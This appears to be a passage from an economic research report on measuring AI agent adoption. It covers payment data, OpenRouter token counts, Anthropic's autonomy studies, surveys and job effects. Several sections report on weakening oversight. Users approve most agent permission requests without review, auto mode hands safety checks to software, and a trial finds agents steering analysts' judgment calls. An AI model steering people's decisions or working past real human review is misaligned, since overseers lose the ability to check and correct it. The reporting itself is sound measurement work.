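Most of the gap comes from who Ramp's customers are. Ramp's rates are far higher than the official ones even within each sector, so having too many software companies among its customers can't alone explain the gap.

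| Sector | Ramp, September 2026 | Census Bureau, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% | about 14% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 33.0% | 8% (end of 2025) |

The Census figures are several months older, but the national rate rose by only about five points between the spring and the autumn, too little to explain gaps this large. Reweighting Ramp's sample to match the country's mix of industries would therefore not make it representative. A restaurant that has moved its expenses onto new software is probably more willing to try other new software than one that hasn't. Ramp's *Ara Answers* describes the company's data as "tech-forward, not just tech", and the research firm SemiAnalysis considers Ramp's customers far more tech-forward than firms in general.

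Payment data do not always show high adoption rates. JPMorganChase used small businesses' payments to measure adoption and found that 10% of firms in its 2025 cohort had paid for an AI service within six months, though that cohort adopted faster than older firms. The rate is low even though the measure is generous, since the bank counts a business as an adopter permanently after one payment.

Payment records can also overstate or understate AI use. A firm whose subscription renews automatically counts as an adopter even if nobody has opened the product for months. It is probably more common for firms to use AI without paying for it. Ramp cannot observe free tools, employees' personal accounts or, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), AI features inside other software. Ramp's adoption rate dipped from 42.5% to 42% in June 2025, possibly because companies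 were looking for the cheapest chatbot, as Holmes suggests in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions*. A firm that switched to a free one would have left Ramp's count without using AI any less.

These omissions make the disagreement with the Census Bureau harder to explain, because they cause Ramp's rate to understate adoption among its own customers. However, Ramp also records purchases that the person who fills in the Census form may not know about, which could explain part of the disagreement.

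The Census rate is the better estimate for American businesses as a whole. Ramp's sample is larger than the roughly 20,000 responses to each Census survey, but it includes only Ramp customers, and adding more of them would not make it more representative. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog reported that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI, although the titles of the data series it used contain the words "Ramp Businesses."

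### Ramp's quarrel with the Census Bureau

Ramp criticised the Census Bureau's survey for nearly a year before the Bureau reworded its question in November 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old wording, which asked about producing goods or services, confused respondents and left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily.

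The Bureau concedes much of this in its document on the change. Some respondents told interviewers that they did not see their business as producing goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others answered no, then later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. A Census economist nevertheless told Ramp that the break in the series was a reason to oppose the change.

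Ramp was right about the Census question, but its wording explains only about a fifth of the gap between the Ramp and Census adoption figures. In November 2025, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put adoption at 45%. The old Census question had last given about 10% and the new one gave 17.3%, so the rewording reduced the gap from 35 points to 28. The rest is mainly due to the difference in who is in the sample.

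Ramp also calls its index a more timely and accurate measure of adoption by American businesses. The timing advantage is small. Ramp published October's figure 11 days after the month ended, while the Bureau takes about 18 days. The accuracy claim holds for payments by Ramp's customers. Ramp sells software for managing AI spending, so it benefits from attention to the subject, though its recent letters have hardly been promotional.

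### Who does the spending

The median firm that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee in October, about the price of a basic subscription. Firms in the top 10% typically spent $801, and those in the top 1% about $10,200. SemiAnalysis estimates that the median Fortune 500 company spent well below $100 per employee a year, when the median Ramp customer spent $136.

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and that most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. One percent of Ramp's whole sample would be about 850 firms. If they doubled their AI budgets while every other customer cut its budget in half, total spending would still rise by 70%:

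0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 1.70

Total spending can therefore rise while AI use falls at almost every firm. It also mostly reflects engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service made up 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks chatbots may explain this growth, so it is weak evidence that firms are using agents. If the growth continues, it would be the first large expansion beyond programming in these records.

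First estimates for the biggest spenders are unreliable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported in September that monthly spending in the top 1% had fallen by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Fortune (2026) covered the report the same week. Ramp had warned that late transactions could change the number, and its later table gives $8,568 for August, which is higher than the original July figure. Ramp may have revised July upward too, so it is unclear whether spending fell at all.

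### Agentic tokens

When a program sends a request through OpenRouter, the marketplace forwards it to the chosen model and logs the number of tokens and whether the response ended with a call to an outside tool. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), which uses its series to study hiring, defines agentic tokens as tokens in responses that end with such a call.

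In the invoice office, the agent's search of the warehouse log would count as agentic, but its last message to the clerk would not, because that step calls no tool. A chatbot that looks up one web page before answering would also count, so the definition captures tool use and only approximately captures agents. A supplier cannot raise this figure by renaming an old product, as it could in a survey.

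| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic (trillions) | Other (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 19.6 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 20.4 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 42.0 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 112.2 | 76.8% |

Agentic tokens grew about 200-fold in a year, and their share of all tokens rose even though other tokens grew nearly sixfold. The share had stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% for four months until Anthropic released version 2.0 of its programming agent, Claude Code, on September 29, 2025, and it has risen every month since.

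Earlier movements were less steady. The share jumped to 15.4% in May 2025 and fell back to 8.5% in June, when the number of agentic tokens dropped by almost half. OpenRouter was then small enough that a few large customers could have caused these swings. Twelve consecutive rises are much stronger evidence of a trend than a change in any single month.

### Two thirds of tokens, a quarter of requests

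Agents use a lot of tokens partly because their software usually resends the record of the job so far at each step, along with the latest result. It does this because the model keeps no memory between requests. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to settle an invoice and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the tenth 10,000, for a total of 55,000. With twenty steps, the total would be 210,000, almost four times as much. A chatbot that answers one question about the same invoice might need 2,000 tokens.

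In OpenRouter's data, agent and programming requests use far more tokens than other requests. OpenRouter sorts a sample of about 0.1% of its requests by type of task. Between June 14 and October 11, 2026, agent tasks such as running workflows used 33.3% of the sampled tokens and programming used 33.2%, about two thirds in total. Agent requests averaged 48,282 tokens and programming requests 61,007, compared with 6,783 for requests to extract or convert data and 9,477 for all other requests.

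Dividing each group's tokens by its average gives the number of requests. For every billion tokens:

agent tasks: 333 million ÷ 48,282 ≈ 6,900 requests

programming: 332 million ÷ 61,007 ≈ 5,400 requests

data tasks: 64 million ÷ 6,783 ≈ 9,400 requests

everything else: 271 million ÷ 9,477 ≈ 28,600 requests

Agent tasks and programming account for 12,300 of 50,300 requests, or about 24.5%, which matches the share in the appendix by Borri and colleagues. They also account for 56.5% of the dollars. Their share of activity on OpenRouter is therefore a quarter, more than half or two thirds, depending on the measure.

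This one-quarter share only approximates the agentic share of requests, because the sample sorts requests by task and the monthly series sorts them by tool calls. For example, a programming question that a model answers without calling tools counts as programming but adds no agentic tokens.

Requests are also an imperfect unit. One agent's job can take dozens of them, so agents would account for a smaller share of completed jobs than of requests. However, the most common task in the sample is classification and tagging, at 26.5% of requests, and programs often send these in bulk with no person waiting for the answer. The three quarters of requests that do not come from agents therefore do not represent three quarters of the people using AI.

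Even within a single kind of job, agents that use more tokens do not reliably get more done. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of programming agents, found that accuracy often peaked at a medium level of spending. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026), costs varied up to 30-fold when the same agent repeated the same task. A company that switched to a more token-efficient model could get just as much done with far fewer tokens.

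Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, then said it was hard to connect higher spending on Claude with greater value for customers.

### Do agents work on Sundays?

If agents worked unattended around the clock, Sunday would account for one seventh (14.3%) of the week's tokens. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its 6.5% share of card transactions. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

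The timing is good evidence that employees start most of it, but weaker evidence that they supervise it, because an agent started on a Tuesday morning may run for an hour without anyone watching. Sunday use may have risen even though its share fell. Sunday's token count rose if total tokens grew by more than 56% over those three quarters, and volume among these customers grew by 37% in just four weeks this autumn.

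The finding is compatible with the OpenRouter series, because most tokens can come from responses that call tools even when a person starts nearly all the tasks. This makes the rise in agentic tokens less alarming for employment than the 76.8% figure makes it sound.

### What OpenRouter covers

Borri and colleagues estimate that their data cover about 2% of the world's token use. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, describe the buyers as application developers who want to be able to switch models, which requires changing only one line of text on OpenRouter. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI developers' own consumer products.

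OpenRouter's token counts can leave out a very large amount of use. SemiAnalysis puts Meta's use in February 2026 at 70 trillion tokens a month, while everyone on OpenRouter together used 48 trillion. The counts also include many customers outside the United States, who accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025, judging by billing addresses (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, *State of AI*, 2025). Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, consider the platform representative of how people use language models. Zhang and colleagues make a narrower claim, which is more convincing.

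OpenRouter's data omit consumer chatbots, which handle a great deal of ordinary conversation, and this raises the agentic share relative to the worldwide share. The data also omit companies that buy programming agents directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, which lowers it. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the 76.8% figure describes only OpenRouter.

The growth in tokens on OpenRouter is probably general, since Zhang and colleagues found that the platform's volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products. But revenue on the platform grew faster than that of the largest AI developers, so part of the growth in spending is specific to OpenRouter.

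The series may also be a useful early signal because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily. A new top model typically appears among an application's ten most-used models one week after it reaches the platform. Companies with annual contracts and long approval processes are likely to adopt new models later, so a rise in agent use on OpenRouter could precede a rise at those companies. Nobody has tested this yet, and there has been only one such rise to test it on.

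### Why tokens, dollars and users diverge

Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by their average price. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, 2026, the customers who track their token use through Ramp bought 37.1% more tokens and spent 8.9% more on them. The average price therefore fell by about 21%:

1.089 ÷ 1.371 ≈ 0.79

Over roughly the same period, the share of firms paying for AI rose by one percentage point. Use grew rapidly by the first measure and moderately by the second, but barely spread by the third.

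Prices have fallen for most of the year. Ramp's average fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. But at Vercel, which runs another gateway between applications and models, the average price rose by almost 20% in May. In July it fell by 13.6% while spending rose by 37%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), so the number of tokens must have risen by nearly 60%.

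Several things lower the average price per token without any supplier cutting its prices. Some companies have made cheaper models the default for their staff. On OpenRouter, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 69.4% of the sampled tokens but only 24.5% of the spending, so their tokens cost about a seventh as much as those of closed models. A developer who moves an agent from a closed model to an open-weight one can cut spending by about 86% for the same work.

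Agents may also lower the average price per token. Suppliers often charge less for text that their systems have recently processed, known as cached tokens, and an agent that resends its record at every step produces many of them. Ramp (2026) treats cached tokens as a proxy for agentic use. A falling average price can therefore reflect more agent use as well as tougher competition.

Better models have the same effect as lower prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because new models offer more for the money. At that rate, a company with a fixed budget can buy more than three times as much at the same quality next year. The work agents do can therefore grow fast while spending stays flat, and a forecaster who takes flat spending as a sign that diffusion has stalled could be badly wrong.

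Ramp's own conclusions about token spending changed within months. In April 2026, its *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* cited the 13-fold rise in token spending as evidence against predictions that spending would level off as tokens became cheap. By September, the company was warning that growth in token volume might not make up for falling prices.

### Revenue

AI developers' revenue is harder to inflate than token counts or survey answers, because customers have to pay and auditors check the accounts of listed companies. But it is a poor measure of agent use, because the same total includes a consumer's chatbot subscription and a bank's bill for programming agents.

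Google is an example of how loosely revenue follows use. *Google's 52x AI Growth* (Tunguz, 2026) summarises the company's February 2026 earnings call, on which Google said that customers' direct use of its models had risen from 7 billion to over 10 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, an increase of about 43%. Its quarterly cloud revenue took a whole year to rise by 48%, to $17.7 billion. Cloud revenue also includes storage and ordinary computing, which dilute AI's contribution.

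Revenue at the leading AI developers grew at historically fast rates in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ramp's records suggest that growth has slowed since. In October 2026, its customers' token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, or about 28% and 6% annualized. Ramp's records leave out consumers and many of the largest corporate buyers, so these rates are not forecasts of the two companies' revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta alone accounts for 3–5% of Anthropic's business, so one customer's decision could affect Anthropic's revenue more than thousands of small firms adopting AI for the first time.

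Payment records appear sooner than company accounts. Ramp published its October figures on November 11, before the fourth quarter was half over, while companies report a quarter's revenue only after it ends. This makes business spending on AI useful for predicting suppliers' revenue. It is less useful for predicting their customers' employment, because an office that doubles its spending on agents may be about to leave a clerk's post vacant or may have more invoices to process.

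## How much work deployed agents are given

Two offices can buy the same agent and give it different amounts of work. In the first, a clerk approves each step the agent takes on an invoice. In the second, the agent settles a hundred invoices overnight and a clerk checks ten of them in the morning. A survey or payment record would count each office as one adopter, but only the second could easily manage with fewer clerks.

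Few companies publish information that would distinguish these offices from one another. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and studies how people use them. Interviews with developers, public code files and a trade publication's survey cover other users, but none covers a representative sample of firms.

### How long agents run

A turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasts from a person's instruction until the agent stops and waits for the next one. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the winter of 2025–26, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes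 in January 2026.

The rise was steady, whereas better models alone would probably have produced jumps when Anthropic released them. Part of the rise therefore likely came from users giving the agent bigger jobs as they grew used to it. The flat median shows that the increase was in the longest turns, while the typical turn remained short. New users who start with small requests may also have held the median down.

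The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of Anthropic's study, compares the longest turns with METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The gap between METR's time horizon and the length of agents' turns is smaller than it looks, because METR measures tasks by how long they take a human, while turn length is how long the agent works. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in 43 minutes. The longest turns may therefore already be close to the time horizon, and most of the unused capability is in ordinary use. Turn length is also a flawed indicator because it falls whenever a faster model does the same job.

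### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so users outside the company may have changed their habits more slowly.

A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In the invoice office example, the clerk would decide to accept the two extra chairs, and the agent would decide which records to search and how to correct the order.

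A typical session had four turns, and each instruction led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A novice's instruction led to about five actions and an expert's to 12, and the difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work and its estimated value. Delegating a lot of work to an agent therefore seems to require someone who understands the job, which is a reason to doubt that firms can hand work to agents and dismiss everyone who used to do it.

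The study leaves out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Agents have the most freedom in those sessions, so the figures understate how much people delegate overall.

### Why fewer interventions need not mean more trust

People may step in less because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because they have stopped checking its work. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026), a consultant's summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, often too quickly to have reviewed them. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they evidently review plans much more closely than individual steps.

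On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. In this mode, software checks whether an action is safe, in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the change as a way to allow longer autonomous work. Any data series on approvals or run length therefore has a break in August 2026, like the one in the Census series where the Bureau reworded its question.

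Agents may strongly influence the decisions that people make themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis that involved several judgment calls. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time at most. Users make 70% of planning decisions in ordinary sessions, but that figure probably overstates their influence because the agent may sway those decisions too.

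Careful review also takes time that people may not have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, notes that this count excludes agents that run entirely on their own. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for people cause 80% of the delays in sessions.

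The six-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how much labour the agents replace. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the company never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Employees may also give agents work that nobody would otherwise have done. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. It may well be one for the shortage of human attention, but few firms have a workforce so skilled at using agents or such cheap access to them.

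### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user delegates a task in one instruction, followed by at most a few requests for corrections, as when a clerk tells Claude to translate a supplier's letter. In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude, for example to find out why two totals differ.

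Augmentation accounted for 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. Automation is much more common when a company's own software sends the requests. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of this traffic as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai.

PPC Land also reports that automation in the business traffic had fallen sharply by February. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a slight increase in augmentation in the same traffic. Both can be true only if many requests moved out of automation but not into augmentation. That looks more like a change in how Anthropic sorted the requests than in how companies work.

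The split on Claude.ai barely changed during months when agentic token use was multiplying on OpenRouter. Much of the growth in delegation took place in other products, which the website's percentages don't cover. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares products. A model rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. For a blog post, the median user went through 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but gave a single instruction in Claude Code.

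The June report's main text gives no overall automation percentage, so the latest overall split dates from February. The split, which economists also use to study young workers' employment, describes how people interact with Claude, not how much labour they save. For example, a ten-second translation counts as automation even if an employee then checks it line by line.

Other developers' logs have similar problems. Researchers at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, have studied agent use, and a 2026 study examined Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Drawing on this work, *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) notes that one task may span several sessions and one session may contain several tasks. It adds that such studies do not match their logs to a standard list of occupational tasks, so their results are hard to compare with measures of exposure to AI.

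### Agents that companies build for themselves

Firms that build their own agents tend to give them little freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, all between April and November 2025. From the survey they kept 86 systems that were in production or a pilot. In 68% of these, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% fewer than five.

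In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model has discretion only within each stage, so it decides more than fixed automation does but less than the agent that settled the chair invoice, which chose its own steps. Firms that report "agents" in surveys may often have something similar.

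Other teams let an agent read live systems but not change them. For example, the agent drafts a bug report and an engineer decides what to do. Among the surveyed systems, 74% relied on people to check the output. Developers said in interviews that they constrain agents because they can't otherwise make them reliable enough. If so, more reliable models could let developers loosen these limits quickly, and a rise in the number of steps agents take would be an early sign.

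Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about checking. Random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 12 and 15 points, but these samples were not random, because the team recruited through events at Berkeley and its own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures are also a year old, and nobody has repeated the survey.

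### The Agentic Adoption Index

In a September 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues looked for delegation in public code using skill files, which are written instructions that tell an agent what a job is and how to do it. For example, a bookkeeper could publish one on matching invoices to orders. Writing a skill file takes more effort than asking a chatbot a question, so the file is better evidence that someone means to delegate the task.

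They started with 3.8 million skill files that others had collected in July 2026 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After removing unreadable, very short, non-English, duplicate and non-work files, they had 887,568. They then took 17,951 descriptions of work tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. A language model turned each description into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, which allowed them to calculate how similar any task is to any skill. The index for an occupation j is

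AAI(j) = Σₜ w(j,t) × [ (1/N) × Σₛ sim(t,s) ]

where sim(t,s) is the similarity between task t and skill s, N is the number of skills, and w(j,t) is the importance of the task within the occupation, with the weights adding up to one.

Computer programmers rank highest at 0.191, followed by software testers at 0.187 and management analysts at 0.185. Software developers and technical writers are also near the top. Oral surgeons rank lowest at 0.041, with roofers and tire builders not far above them.

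The formula's weakness is that it averages over all the files. A skill that did an accountant's work perfectly would add almost nothing to the accountant's score, since it would be one file among nearly 888,000. A high score means that an occupation's tasks read like typical skill files, and technically sophisticated early adopters wrote most of them. Industrial production managers rank seventh, ahead of web developers, which is more likely due to the wording of their tasks than to heavy use of agents in factories.

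Across occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.56 with a measure of what AI could do, but only 0.26 with actual use of Claude. Lee and colleagues infer that people build agents only where the technology is reliable, but the same pattern would appear if the index measured resemblance between texts more than adoption. A second collection of about 53,000 skills, from a marketplace run by the agent company Manus, gave similar results, so GitHub alone is unlikely to explain them. It is still unclear what the index measures.

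The index rises with pay, except among occupations that require the most education. Lee and colleagues controlled for how much of each occupation's work existing AI tools could speed up. Their estimates imply that doubling the wage raises the index by about 0.025 among occupations that require a bachelor's degree and lowers it by about 0.013 among those that require a master's degree or more. The increase of 0.025 is large, since the middle half of all occupations lies between 0.09 and 0.12.

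Lee and colleagues suggest that the highest-paid work may depend on judgment that nobody can write down in advance, or that professionals may be able to write it down but prefer not to. They say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A simpler possible explanation is that some highly paid people work with their hands. Five of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are dentists, surgeons and other medical specialists. Controlling for AI tools should remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

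Public files reveal little about private firms. A bank's instructions for paying invoices would contain its approval limits and suppliers' names, so the bank would be unlikely to publish them. A file on GitHub also doesn't show what its author does for a living, whether anyone runs it, how often, or who checks the result. A programmer can write a skill for accountants that no accountant uses. The index is most useful for showing what enthusiasts are trying to automate, and a change in its ranking over time would be more informative than the first ranking.

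### Changes that no person approves

Companies usually have someone approve a software change before it reaches customers. VentureBeat, a technology publication, surveys companies on whether they let agents skip this step. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they allowed some changes based on automated tests alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

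The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes, but only for certain low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were still building the systems to allow them.

August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that use autonomous agents. If both months were random samples and July's group was the same size, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 118 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 118) ≈ 0.061

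or about six points. The fall of 19 points is three times that. Even if July's group had only 30 people, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

But VentureBeat's respondents are readers and panel members who chose to take part, and it surveyed different people each month. Purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb notes that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger proportion does not explain the decline, but other differences between the groups might. Reported use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies seldom change their tools that fast. A more natural explanation is that the August respondents came from different kinds of companies.

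Two such samples can't establish a trend, but they would justify a closer look if several later surveys, preferably of the same people, gave similar results. One plausible reason for caution appears only in the August data. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year.

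### Agents that companies give up

In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. No public dataset tracks agents from trial to withdrawal.

The existing studies mostly cover deployments that lasted. Pan and colleagues included only systems in production or pilot use. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies, all of which use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, but a company that tried this and gave up would be missing from the sample. Anthropic's logs do record failure within a session. When a programming session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and other users 5–7% of the time. Abandoning a session may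 waste an afternoon, which is a smaller setback than abandoning a project, after which a firm may go back to hiring clerks.

Adoption can keep growing even when companies cancel a large share of their agent projects. If companies started 100 projects this year and 300 next year, and cancelled 40% of each group, they would have 60 agents in use from the first year and 180 from the second. Forecasters therefore need both the number of projects started and the share that survive. They should also count projects that companies replace with a better agent separately from those they end without a replacement.

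### Which measures to track

The most useful measures for judging how agents affect employment would be the share of tasks that agents finish without review and the share of agents still in use a year after their trial. Both are directly relevant to whether a firm needs fewer people, but neither is published regularly. Measures that developers can take from their logs are easier to obtain, but they are hard to interpret without a second figure for context.

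| Measure | Latest public data | Read it together with |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | Anthropic, to January 2026 | Actions per run, because faster models shorten runs |
| Interventions per session | Anthropic's own staff, to December 2025 | Errors found later, because people may stop checking |
| Actions per instruction | Anthropic, to April 2026 | The volume of unattended use, which the figure omits |
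| Automation and augmentation | Anthropic, February 2026 for Claude.ai | The mix of products people use |
| Changes released without review | VentureBeat, August 2026 | Who answered, and the share that is only planned |
| Agents in use a year after trial | None | The number of new trials |

Organizations other than AI developers can also measure turn length. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, uses it to classify programming agents. Only the Economic Index has appeared on a nearly regular schedule, with reports in September 2025 and in January, March and June 2026. Anthropic's accompanying dashboard was still dated June 26 in mid-November.

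## Employment trends in occupations exposed to AI

If AI is replacing human work, employment should weaken first in the occupations whose tasks it can do. Economists test this by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI, then comparing job growth in more and less exposed occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In American payroll records, employment of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. Household surveys of the whole workforce show little or no difference between exposed occupations and the rest. Both findings can be true because young workers in exposed jobs make up only about 4% of the employees in the payroll records. Whether AI caused the gap among young workers is much less clear, and most of that gap opened before agents were widely used.

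### How researchers score occupations

Most exposure scores start from the tasks the O*NET database lists for each occupation. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had people and GPT-4 rate each task. In the version that most of the payroll research uses, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average of its task scores.

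Suppose an accounts clerk has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for three of them, such as drafting letters, and software built on a model could do so for four more, such as matching invoices to orders. The clerk's score is

(3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a report for Anthropic, score occupations by what people already use AI for, rather than by what it could do. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, explain how the score works. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible for AI and people use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. The score is the weighted time spent on these tasks divided by the time spent on all the occupation's tasks. If clerks delegated tasks that fill 10% of their time to Claude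 and worked with it on tasks that fill another 20%, the score would be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. In Meng and Chen's data, 379 occupations score exactly zero.

Neither score measures how many hours people work with AI or accounts for changes in demand. If AI makes bookkeeping cheaper, firms may buy more of it and keep their bookkeepers. Because the scores conflict for some occupations, a result found with only one of them deserves little weight.

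### Difference-in-differences

Once they have scores, researchers usually compare how employment changed in two groups. The difference-in-differences is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the comparison group:

D = (E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where E is employment in exposed occupations, C is employment in less exposed ones, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after.

The best-known study gives four numbers to put into the formula. Set employment of 22–25-year-olds in both groups to 100 in November 2022. By June 2026 it had fallen to about 89 in the more exposed occupations and risen to about 110 in the others:

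D = (89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −21

Employment in the exposed group fell by 11%, from an index of 100 to 89, while the other group's rose to 110. The "19%" in the headlines comes from comparing the two groups, since 89 is 19% less than 110. It includes both the actual decline and the jobs the exposed group would have added if it had grown as fast as the other.

The result measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have grown equally without it. Researchers cannot test that assumption directly, although similar growth before 2022 would make it more believable. Meng and Chen point out that workers who change occupation also distort the comparison. If five people who would have taken exposed jobs find work in the comparison group instead, the exposed group has five fewer workers and the comparison group five more, so the measured gap grows by ten even though nobody is out of work.

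### Young workers in payroll records

The four numbers come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and last revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The main sample is the firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five equal groups, or quintiles, by exposure score. The exposed group in the example is the top two quintiles.

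The sample shows no widespread displacement across all ages combined. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Among workers aged 35–49 in the two most exposed quintiles, it grew by about 10%.

The gap among the young is large but barely affects the total. People aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of the workers in a closely related ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the top two quintiles, which comes to 4.2% of all employees. A shortfall of 21 points in that group equals about 0.9% of total employment:

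0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009

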